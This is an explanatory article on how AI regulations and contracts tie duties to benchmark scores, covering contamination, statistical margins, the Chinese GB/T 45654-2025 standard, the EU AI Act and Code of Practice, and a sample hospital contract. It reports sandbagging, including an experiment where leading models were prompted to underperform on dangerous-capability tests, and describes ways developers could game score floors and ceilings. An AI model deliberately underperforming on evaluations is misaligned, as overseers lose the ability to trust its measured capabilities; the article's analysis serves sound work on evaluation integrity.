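# Test-score thresholds in AI regulation and contracts, and how they can be gamed

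## What a test-score threshold is and what can go wrong with it

A test-score threshold is a condition in a law, technical standard or contract that makes a right or duty of an AI developer depend on how a model scores on a fixed set of questions. For example, a vendor may owe its customer a refund if its chatbot gives too many unsafe answers, or a regulator may demand extra security from a company whose model does too well on questions about pathogens. AI researchers built such tests to compare models and usually call them benchmarks. A benchmark, or more plainly a test battery, is a defined collection of questions or tasks that is used as a single test and has its own scoring rules. An item is one question or task in the battery, and the threshold itself is the score at which the legal or contractual consequence follows.

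### Training and testing a language model

Developers build a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in two broad stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, to adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, they adjust the same numbers further with a smaller amount of material, made up of example questions with good answers and reward signals for replies that human raters approve or that pass automatic checks. Further training on a chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning.

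Testing happens after training and normally doesn't change the model. A tester gives the model each test item, records its answer and scores it by checking for an exact match with a stored answer, running the code the model wrote, or having a second language model grade it. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, works this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning that uses short written answers scored by exact match.

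Those word problems are a sample from a much larger set of possible problems, and the score is useful because it predicts how the model will do on the rest. The prediction holds only if the model works out the test problems the same way it would work out new ones. If the test problems and their answers were in the training text, the model can reproduce the stored answers, and a buyer can learn little from the score about how it will do on other problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92 percent in an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having had the answer key beforehand. Nobody can tell them apart by the mark alone, and outsiders generally cannot inspect a model's training text.

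Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. This can easily happen by accident. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), web crawlers pick up the files in which researchers publish test questions, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems with their solutions, and fine-tuning collections include similar questions and answers. Some developers also add test items deliberately to rank higher on a public leaderboard.

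The usual defence is a held-out set, which is a set of items kept from the developer so that they can measure performance on unseen questions. Secrecy has disputed drawbacks, and it is only a partial defence. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private test in clinical genomics whose writers drew the questions from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were on the web, and a model trained on them could answer from memory.

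### Floors, ceilings and the parties to a test

Any test score that has consequences involves four roles. The developer builds the model. The test owner writes and maintains the items and controls who may see them. The tester runs the model on the items and reports the score. The relying party is a buyer, insurer, regulator or member of the public who acts on the score without having run the test. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that downloads a public test, runs it on its own model and publishes the score is also the tester, so the relying party has to trust the organisation with the most to gain from the result.

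Whether a developer gains from a score that is too high or too low depends on which side of the threshold it wants to be on. A pass floor is a threshold the developer wants to be above, such as a minimum rate of safe answers, so the developer gains from an inflated score. Suppose a hospital group buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Under the contract, a tester asks the chatbot 500 of these questions, and the hospital may cancel if fewer than 90 percent of the answers are safe. (China already has a 90 percent rule for generative AI services.) A vendor whose chatbot answers 85 percent of real patients' questions safely, but scores 91 percent on the test, keeps the contract.

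A capability ceiling is a threshold the developer wants to stay below, because a high score brings extra duties. Suppose a statute requires an outside security review before release for any model that solves more than 60 percent of 200 problems in laboratory virology. A developer whose model could solve 70 percent would avoid months of delay if the recorded score were 58 percent. Deliberately scoring below true ability is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model brings it about. Sandbagging is technically feasible. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2024, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while the models performed normally on tests of harmless ones.

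The kind of threshold also affects how a developer handles test items that accidentally end up in its training data. These items raise the model's score, so a developer that has to meet a floor has little reason to search for them. A developer that has to stay under a ceiling has a strong reason to filter them out, because they make the model look more dangerous than it is. An auditor who looks only for inflated scores would miss a developer that cheats by lowering its score to stay under a ceiling.

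### Why lawmakers and buyers want a number

Cost is part of the appeal of test-score thresholds. Eriksson and colleagues report that developers regard automated test batteries as fairly cheap and quick, and can run them regularly during development. Red teaming, in which people attack a model by hand to find its weaknesses, takes skilled labour and produces findings that vary with the team. With scores from a common battery, a buyer can compare five vendors in one table.

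A numerical threshold also shortens arguments. Two lawyers could argue for a year about whether a chatbot is "reasonably safe", but if the contract requires 90 percent safe answers, they can quickly agree that 441 out of 500 is too few. The parties can still disagree about how to score the answers, though they can settle the scoring rule before either knows whom it will favour.

*Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) describes a similar arrangement in schools, in which a local education authority hired an outside company to teach a group of pupils and paid it according to their measured achievement. Nearly 100 school districts had used this method for reading and mathematics. Hall and Stucker thought its future would depend partly on whether people accepted test scores as a definition of what schooling is for.

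In an experiment of this kind in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, the contractors' pay depended on the gains of individual pupils. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the children the answers to items in the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and the wording of the agreement gave them some support.

Social scientists have two maxims for what happened there. One is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. A number can track quality well while people are pursuing quality itself, but once they are rewarded for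 the number, they find ways to improve it without improving quality.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana the marks stopped showing what the pupils knew, and teaching suffered too, because lesson time went into the answers to one test. Similarly, a chatbot vendor that has to meet the hospital's minimum score could spend its whole safety budget on the kinds of question in the test battery and neglect the rest.

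Both maxims describe a tendency but don't estimate its size, which will depend on the stakes and on how easily someone can change the score. Campbell thought achievement tests could still be valuable where teachers aimed at general competence.

### Bad luck, tuning and the wrong target

A test score can mislead the people who rely on it if it is wrong by chance, if it is wrong because someone tuned the model to the test, or if it is correct but the tests measure the wrong thing. These problems have different remedies.

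A model's score depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. If a model would answer a share *p* of all possible questions safely, and a tester draws *n* of them independently at random, the typical gap between the score and *p* is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 90 percent and 500 items, it is about 1.3 percentage points. A chatbot whose true rate is 89 percent has roughly a one-in-four chance of clearing the hospital's 90 percent floor, and one whose true rate is 91 percent has roughly a one-in-five chance of missing it. Halving the error takes four times as many items. Scores can also vary between runs because a model usually picks its words partly at random, and small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can affect them too.

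Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anyone who writes a published benchmark into a contract will therefore probably have to work out the margin of error themselves.

Tuning to the test means changing or selecting a model to improve its score on the battery more than the quality the battery should measure. Deliberate contamination is a crude form of this. A milder form is to build ten candidate models and release the one that scores best. Accidental contamination produces the same sort of error, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process, in which researchers keep techniques that raise the score on a popular battery until the techniques themselves fit that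 battery.

The effect can be large for very little effort. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned copies of a small open model on different data and tested them on six batteries of mathematics and science questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 ordinary examples | 42.47% |
| 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of all six batteries | 53.27% |
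| 1.2 million ordinary examples | 61.18% |

Fewer than 4,000 contaminated examples produced more than half of the improvement that otherwise took 1.2 million uncontaminated ones. The score rose from 21.67 to 40.00 percent on one competition exam but did not change on another.

However, a comparison like this cannot fully separate stored answers from improved skill, because good test questions are also good practice material. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates the two by using 2,048 multiple-choice programming tasks in which the right answer, one of four choices, depended on an arbitrary private fact that a model could not work out through skill. For each of two open models and each of two kinds of task, Singh trained two versions, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks. The models scored about 25 percent without the answers, as expected from guessing, and between 3.2 and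 10.7 percentage points higher with them.

Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the advantage, which still ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh changed the structure of the data or the programming interface but kept the underlying problem, the advantage was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Because the advantage varies between models and kinds of task, nobody can correct a suspect score by subtracting a standard amount.

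Those experiments added the answers late in training, by fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) covers exposure during pretraining. The researchers trained dozens of models on text that contained varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

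The remaining failure concerns validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Eriksson and colleagues recount the case of an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The classifier was recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20 percent. The original score would have been useless to a doctor looking for untreated patients, even though it was neither lucky nor rigged.

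A test can be valid and still yield inflated scores. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in its scores over the years, because models do significantly worse on new, similar questions.

Safety batteries are a weaker basis for a threshold. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 batteries and checked whether batteries with the same declared subject ranked the models alike. For safety subjects, the agreement was often weak. Some of the batteries may be poor, or their writers may have defined the same word in different but equally defensible ways. Either way, a lawmaker's choice of battery can decide which companies pass.

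Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. A bias threshold based on it would tend to pass the models that reason best, however biased they are. Making the test longer or keeping its questions secret would not fix this.

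## Regulations that already use test results

Chinese chatbot providers already face a minimum passing score, much like the one in the hospital group's contract. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90 percent of answers to be acceptable. The European Union uses scores mainly to decide which models need closer supervision, so developers there usually benefit from scoring low.

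### How a Chinese provider tests its model

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters came from state bodies, universities and companies in the industry, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

An appendix lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs and violations of individual rights, such as disclosing a trade secret or invading someone's privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

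A second appendix describes the test. The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and medium the service offers. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. The provider also writes the criteria for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks, and updates the bank at least once a month.

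The tester then draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and people judge the model's answers. In a second check, lists of forbidden keywords and classification models (programs that sort text into categories) are used to judge answers to at least 1,000 random questions. The provider prepares those tools too. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the questions in each check. The score applies to the model's raw output, before any filter the provider has added to its service, so users may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests.

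Luck affects a test of 1,000 questions less than the hospital's test of 500, but a model with a true rate of 89 percent would still have about a one-in-six chance of passing one such check. The standard makes no allowance for this. The question bank is a larger source of uncertainty. The 1,000 questions are drawn at random from the bank's 2,000, so they should resemble the bank as a whole, but they will resemble what users ask only if the provider wrote the bank carefully.

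The 90 percent threshold also applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for any one of them. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions, including 50 on each political and discrimination risk. A model that gave unacceptable answers to every question on three of those risks, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and age discrimination, would lose only 7.5 percentage points and would still pass if it did well on the other questions.

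A model could also reach 90 percent by refusing to answer almost everything, since a refusal rarely contains prohibited content. To guard against this, the tester draws at least 300 questions from each of two other banks, one with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and one with at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second.

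The bank of questions to answer covers subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. These subjects are close to those in the bank of questions to refuse, so a provider that trained its model to refuse whenever a user mentioned Chinese politics would do well on that bank and fail the other. A provider of a specialised model, such as a legal or engineering assistant, may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions to answer if it moves them to the bank of questions to refuse.

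### Optimising the model on test questions

Section 5.1 of the standard, on training, requires providers to treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. One of its suggestions for improving safety is to build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model, and then retest the model. The standard defines this bank as a collection of questions that can cause the model to produce risky outputs.

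Finding questions that a model handles badly and training it on better answers is a sensible way to make it safer, and it is common practice among developers. But the later test is informative only if it uses different questions, and the standard doesn't require separate question banks for optimisation and assessment. A provider could use the same bank for both and still comply. The provider also has a reason to keep a record of the training, because an assessor has to look for evidence of safety optimisation and the test results that followed.

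Other rules in the same document require separation, but none of them covers test questions. People who label a batch of training data must not also review it. Providers should store safety labels apart from other data, and they must keep the computers or software environments they use for training separate from those that serve users.

The EU AI Act distinguishes training, validation and testing data (definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to help the developer tune the learning process, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before release. Under these definitions, a bank of test questions that a provider uses to optimise its model is training or validation data, so a score on it is not an independent evaluation.

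The monthly updates help only a little, because the standard sets no minimum number of questions a provider must replace and doesn't reserve the new ones for the next assessment. A provider could add ten questions a month to a bank of 2,000 and train on all of them.

### How a recommended standard gains force

GB/T marks a national standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The standard's practical force comes from filing, in which providers of services that can influence public opinion register with the authorities. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, include this procedure.

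The 2025 standard is based on an earlier technical document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under that document, providers that file should assess themselves by its methods and submit the report. According to its introduction, the 2025 standard also supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A provider that ignored the standard would therefore have to convince the authorities by some other means that its service was safe.

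Its main text makes the 90 percent minimum a requirement, but the bank sizes, the sample sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". However, a note under the 90 percent rule points to that appendix for the test method. On refusals, the main text sets only a general duty to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or plainly invite illegal or harmful answers, and to answer all others.

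Oversight departments and outside evaluators may also use the standard as a reference. An official could test the model on new questions with the same 90 percent mark, which would be much harder to pass for a provider that had trained the model on its own question bank. But the standard does not require officials to do this. If they only read the provider's report, they are relying on a score for which the provider wrote the questions, perhaps trained the model on them, and graded the answers by its own criteria. In a note to their English translation, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

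### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

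The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, lists two ways for a model to enter this class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The first route is a capability threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. Because Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or a score, a developer that wanted to keep its model outside the class would not know which test to underperform on.

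The only number in the article is a computation threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. This threshold is much harder to evade than a test, because a model's answers don't change how much computation was used to train it. But computation is only a rough guide to ability, and better algorithms can produce the same ability with less of it. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and add to the benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary.

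An official list of benchmarks did not look imminent in early 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note that the news service MLex had seen. According to the note, the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the computation threshold, but it had set aside other matters, including the criteria for systemic risk.

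Those criteria, set out in Annex XIII to the Act, guide the Commission when it puts a model in the class by its own decision. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The European Commission also counts evaluations of the model's capabilities among the criteria. It only has to take the criteria into account, so a score is one consideration among several.

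Test scores may also help a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 allows a provider to make this argument, based on the model's specific characteristics, even if the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider fails to substantiate it, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities would be obvious evidence, and the provider would have an incentive to present the tests on which its model did worst.

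### Test quality in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model properly. Most of that detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show it by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers systemic risk.

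That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires rigorous testing before a company puts a model on the market. The tests must have internal validity, which means the results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. They must also have external validity, which is how well the results predict the model's behaviour outside the test. Finally, they must be reproducible, so that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

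Contamination comes under internal validity. The glossary lists ways for a company to demonstrate internal validity, including "preventing use of test data in training". One suggested method is a train-test split, in which the developer divides a set of questions and trains on only one part. Another is to respect canary strings, unique markers that test writers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data.

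This goes further than the Chinese standard but doesn't ban training on test questions outright. The glossary lists the measure as an example of how a company may show internal validity, and the proof can differ between risks and methods. A company that had trained on a public set of tests could try to meet the requirement another way, though it would struggle to explain why the score was still accurate. The same entry also lists large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and repeated runs under varied conditions. These would address the missing error margins that Bean and colleagues found in most published benchmark research.

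Because these tests look for dangerous abilities, an undetected flaw in them could make a model appear safer than it is. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. Testers may train the model further, improve the prompts, or give it tools and more computing time. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it, and they must minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

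These duties apply to the full assessment a company carries out before release and after major changes. Companies also run quicker tests during development at points they choose, for example after a certain amount of training, but those tests don't have to meet the same standard.

### The exemption for models that score no higher

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed. Repeating every check on each version would take time and might reveal little, so the Code has a lighter regime for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, a model must separately meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2 for each kind of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

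The main numerical condition is that the new model's scores on relevant and up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" must all be lower than or equal to those of a "safe reference model", within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk.

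This sets a capability ceiling at the score of another model, the reference model. Suppose a developer already sells a model that solves 48 percent of a set of virology problems. A new model that solves 47 percent can qualify for the lighter regime on biological risk if it meets the other conditions. A model that solves 55 percent normally cannot, although the developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that brings no material increase in risk. The developer benefits equally from a low score for the new model and a high score for the reference model.

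Four benefits follow from staying under the ceiling:

| Duty in the Code | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release | The developer may rely on its own tests for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | The duty falls away for that risk |
| Send the authorities an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months | The duty falls away if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
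| Publish a summary of the report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks | The duty falls away |

The developer still has to identify risks, run its own tests on the model and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report must justify using the exemption and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. But the exemption, which removes most outside scrutiny, is based on scores that the developer may have produced itself. An independent evaluator would be well placed to discover whether the developer had deliberately lowered the new model's scores, but under the exemption the developer does not have to use one.

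The rules on test quality offer some protection. The Code requires developers to run the light-weight benchmarks rigorously, so a hasty test with poor prompts should not be enough. They must also include a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model.

Contamination in the reference model is harder to deal with. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model predates the Code's rules on test data. If its training data included the virology problems and their answers, its score of 48 percent overstates its ability. A newer model whose developer filtered out those problems might score 47 percent while being more capable. Filtering is good practice and makes the new model's score more accurate, but here it would help a more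 dangerous model qualify.

The ceiling could also rise over time. A newer model can become a reference model once its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The conditions do not exclude a model that qualified for the exemption, so a developer could release a series of models, each compared with the one before and each a little more capable. The condition about material increases in risk should stop this eventually, but somebody would have to compare the latest model with the first to notice the increase. If a reference model loses its status, a developer relying on it has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had avoided.

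The Code also exempts a developer from its rules on preventing model theft if the developer's model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model when a better one is freely available. This is another capability ceiling, and it rises whenever someone releases a stronger open model. The Code doesn't specify a benchmark for the comparison, and a model that is weaker than an open one in general may still be stronger at a particular dangerous task.

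### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The Code lets developers set their own threshold for releasing a model. Each signatory defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. A company might, for example, put a model that helps novices complete a certain laboratory task in a tier that requires stronger safeguards. A company must not proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, but it writes the criteria for that judgement and usually chooses the tests.

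The leading state laws in the United States take a similar approach. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also leaves the thresholds to developers, and neither law prescribes a test battery or a score.

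The regimes differ most in who makes each choice:

| Regime | Questions | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider writes them | The standard gives the risks, bank sizes and sample sizes | 90 percent acceptable answers, plus the two refusal rates |
| AI Act, Article 51 | Open | "Appropriate" technical methods | No score; a presumption above 10^25 operations |
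| EU Code, lighter regime | The developer chooses suitable benchmarks | The Code has general rules on test quality | The reference model's scores |
| EU Code, release decisions | The developer chooses suitable tests | The Code has general rules on test quality | The developer's own risk tiers |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer chooses | The developer describes its method | The developer's own thresholds |

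None of these regimes prescribes the test questions. China's comes closest to a conventional exam, with a detailed method and a pass mark, but each provider writes its own questions. If two Chinese providers both report 93 percent, one may have a safer model and the other easier questions, and a buyer cannot tell which from the scores alone. Under the EU Code, developers can choose the same published benchmark, which makes their scores easier to compare but also exposes them to contamination.

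## Writing a test and a pass mark into a contract or rule

A buyer that negotiates its own contract can make the choices that these regimes leave to developers. It can specify the questions, appoint the tester and decide in advance what happens if the model changes or the test proves faulty. The hospital group's contract for a medicines chatbot, with its 500 questions and 90 percent pass mark, did not settle most of these points. The fuller version below, which uses 1,000 questions, is only an illustration, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local law.

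> 1. Purpose. The test estimates the share of patients' questions about their medicines that the System answers safely. An answer is unsafe if following it could cause harm that a competent pharmacist would have prevented.
> 2. Questions. For each test, the Tester draws 1,000 unused questions at random from version 2 of the Medicines Question Bank. The Supplier has no access to the bank.
> 3. System. The Tester tests the service as patients receive it, with the model version, instructions, filters and settings listed in Schedule A.
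> 4. Scoring. Two pharmacists grade each answer under the rules in Schedule B. A third decides where they disagree.
> 5. Pass mark. The System passes if at least 91.9 percent of its answers are safe.
> 6. Updates. The Supplier may not change anything in Schedule A until the changed System has passed a new test.
> 7. Attempts. After a failure, the Supplier may retake the test once, on new questions. The Tester reports both scores.
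> 8. Faulty questions. Either party may challenge a question within ten working days of the result. An independent Expert reviews it, along with a random sample of unchallenged questions, and removes any that are faulty. Questions the Supplier has seen are removed from the bank.
> 9. Replacement. If the bank leaks, or the Expert finds that more than 5 percent of it is faulty, the Expert chooses a new bank and pass mark within 60 days. The last valid result stands until then.
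> 10. Training. The Supplier promises that nobody has trained, adjusted or selected the System using the bank's questions, their answers or close copies. It keeps its training records for three years after each test and lets the Expert inspect them.
> 11. Failure. If the System fails its retake, the Customer may suspend it, require the last version that passed, or end the contract. If the Supplier breaks its promise on training, the Customer may end the contract and recover all fees paid since the affected test.

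A statute or technical standard has to settle the same points, with a public authority in the customer's place.

### The quality, the questions and the system

The paragraph stating the contract's purpose separates the score from what the hospital is paying for. A supplier that signed it could hardly use the Texarkana contractors' excuse that a higher score was the agreed goal, because the clause says the score is only an estimate of how safely the system answers patients. Graders and any later arbitrator can also use the definition of an unsafe answer to help decide cases that the scoring rules don't cover.

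In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to list and justify the assumptions that connect a test to a conclusion about safety, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For a capability ceiling, an especially important assumption is that a model must be able to solve the test problems in order to do the dangerous task. If a model could do that task another way, it could score low on a set of virology problems, stay under the ceiling and still be dangerous.

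Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well, and argue that development should halt where the justification is inadequate. A hospital hardly needs to go that far, but it can ask the test owner to explain in writing why the question bank resembles what patients ask.

The question bank needs a version number because test owners correct items, add new ones and change the scoring program, and any of these changes can move a score across the threshold. Schedule A should give the model's exact version because suppliers often sell whichever version is newest under the same name. It should also list the standing instructions the supplier adds to every conversation, any search tools or filters, and the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

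The hospital's tester leaves the filters on because the hospital cares about what patients see, but a regulator that wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs them off. The General Services Administration (GSA), a purchasing agency for the US government, takes the hospital's approach in its standard clause for buying language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as users receive it. Zava advises private buyers to run such tests during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate version of the model would not show how the real service behaves.

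The tester should be independent of the supplier, or at least use questions the supplier has never seen. Vought, the director of the White House budget office, gave most federal agencies similar instructions in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. These data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. An agency may let a vendor do the testing instead, but it must monitor the work closely and, if feasible, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

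Graders make mistakes too, and a larger sample does not cancel mistakes that all go in one direction. If the pharmacists overlook one unsafe answer in ten, a system that is safe 89 percent of the time will appear safe about 90.1 percent of the time. Double grading reduces this risk at roughly twice the cost. If a language model does the grading, the contract should also specify its version and instructions, because a new grader can change the score of an unchanged system.

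### The pass mark and the margin of error

Suppose the hospital set the pass mark at 90 percent, or 900 safe answers out of 1,000. As in the Chinese test of the same size, a system whose true rate is 89 percent would pass about 17 percent of the time. If the supplier could take the test five times, with an independent sample of questions each time, the system would have about a 40 percent chance (0.83^5) of failing every time. It would have about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once without becoming any safer.

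To be confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent, the hospital has to ask for a higher score. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, a system with a true rate of exactly 90 percent should reach the mark no more than one time in twenty. For *n* independent questions, the mark is approximately

0.90 + 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*)

The square root is the standard error. By luck alone, a score lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its average only 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the result is about 91.6 percent, or 916 safe answers. With the original 500 questions, the hospital would need 462 safe answers, or 92.4 percent.

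| True rate of safe answers | Chance of scoring 900 or more | Chance of doing so at least once in five attempts | Chance of scoring 916 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 13% | under 1% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% | under 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | over 99% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | over 99% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |

With a mark of 900, the hospital and its patients bear most of the risk, because they may get a system slightly worse than the contract promised. With a mark of 916, much of the risk moves to the supplier. A system that is safe 92 percent of the time, comfortably above the hospital's requirement, would fail the test three times in ten. A supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system with a true rate of about 93 percent, and it will probably charge for the extra work.

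The sample clause has a slightly higher mark, 91.9 percent, because it allows a retake. With a mark of 916 and two attempts, a system with a true rate of 90 percent would have nearly a 10 percent chance of passing at least once. A mark of 919 lowers that chance to below 5 percent. If the contract allowed five attempts, the mark would have to be about 922. These figures assume new questions on each attempt, because a supplier that retakes the same questions can learn from its earlier results.

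Extra questions help both sides more than extra attempts do. If the tester asked 5,000 questions in a single test, the pass mark needed for 95 percent confidence would fall to about 90.7 percent, and a system with a true rate of 92 percent would almost never fail. But someone has to write the extra questions, and the pharmacists have to grade five times as many answers. The gain is also smaller if the questions are not independent. A system that misunderstands one drug may fail all twenty questions about it, so the hospital learns little more from those twenty than it would from two or three.

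A capability ceiling reverses the risks. Under the virology statute, which sets a ceiling of 60 percent on 200 problems, a model with a true rate of 62 percent would escape review about 30 percent of the time, and the public would bear the consequences. A cautious legislature could require a review unless the score shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no more than 60 percent. To avoid review, a model would then have to solve no more than 108 problems (54 percent), and developers would bear the cost of some unnecessary reviews.

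### Updates to the system

A pass applies only to the system that took the test, and suppliers change their systems often. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A company that had built a service on that model had 61 days to find and test a replacement. OpenAI had scheduled its dashboard for running tests to shut down the same day, so some customers risked losing their testing software just when they needed it.

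Under the sample clause, a changed system must pass before patients use it. Vought encourages federal agencies to ask for something similar, either a performance standard that each new version must meet before deployment or a return to the previous version if the new one falls short. The hospital should ask how long the old version will remain available, because a supplier that rents its model from another company may not control that.

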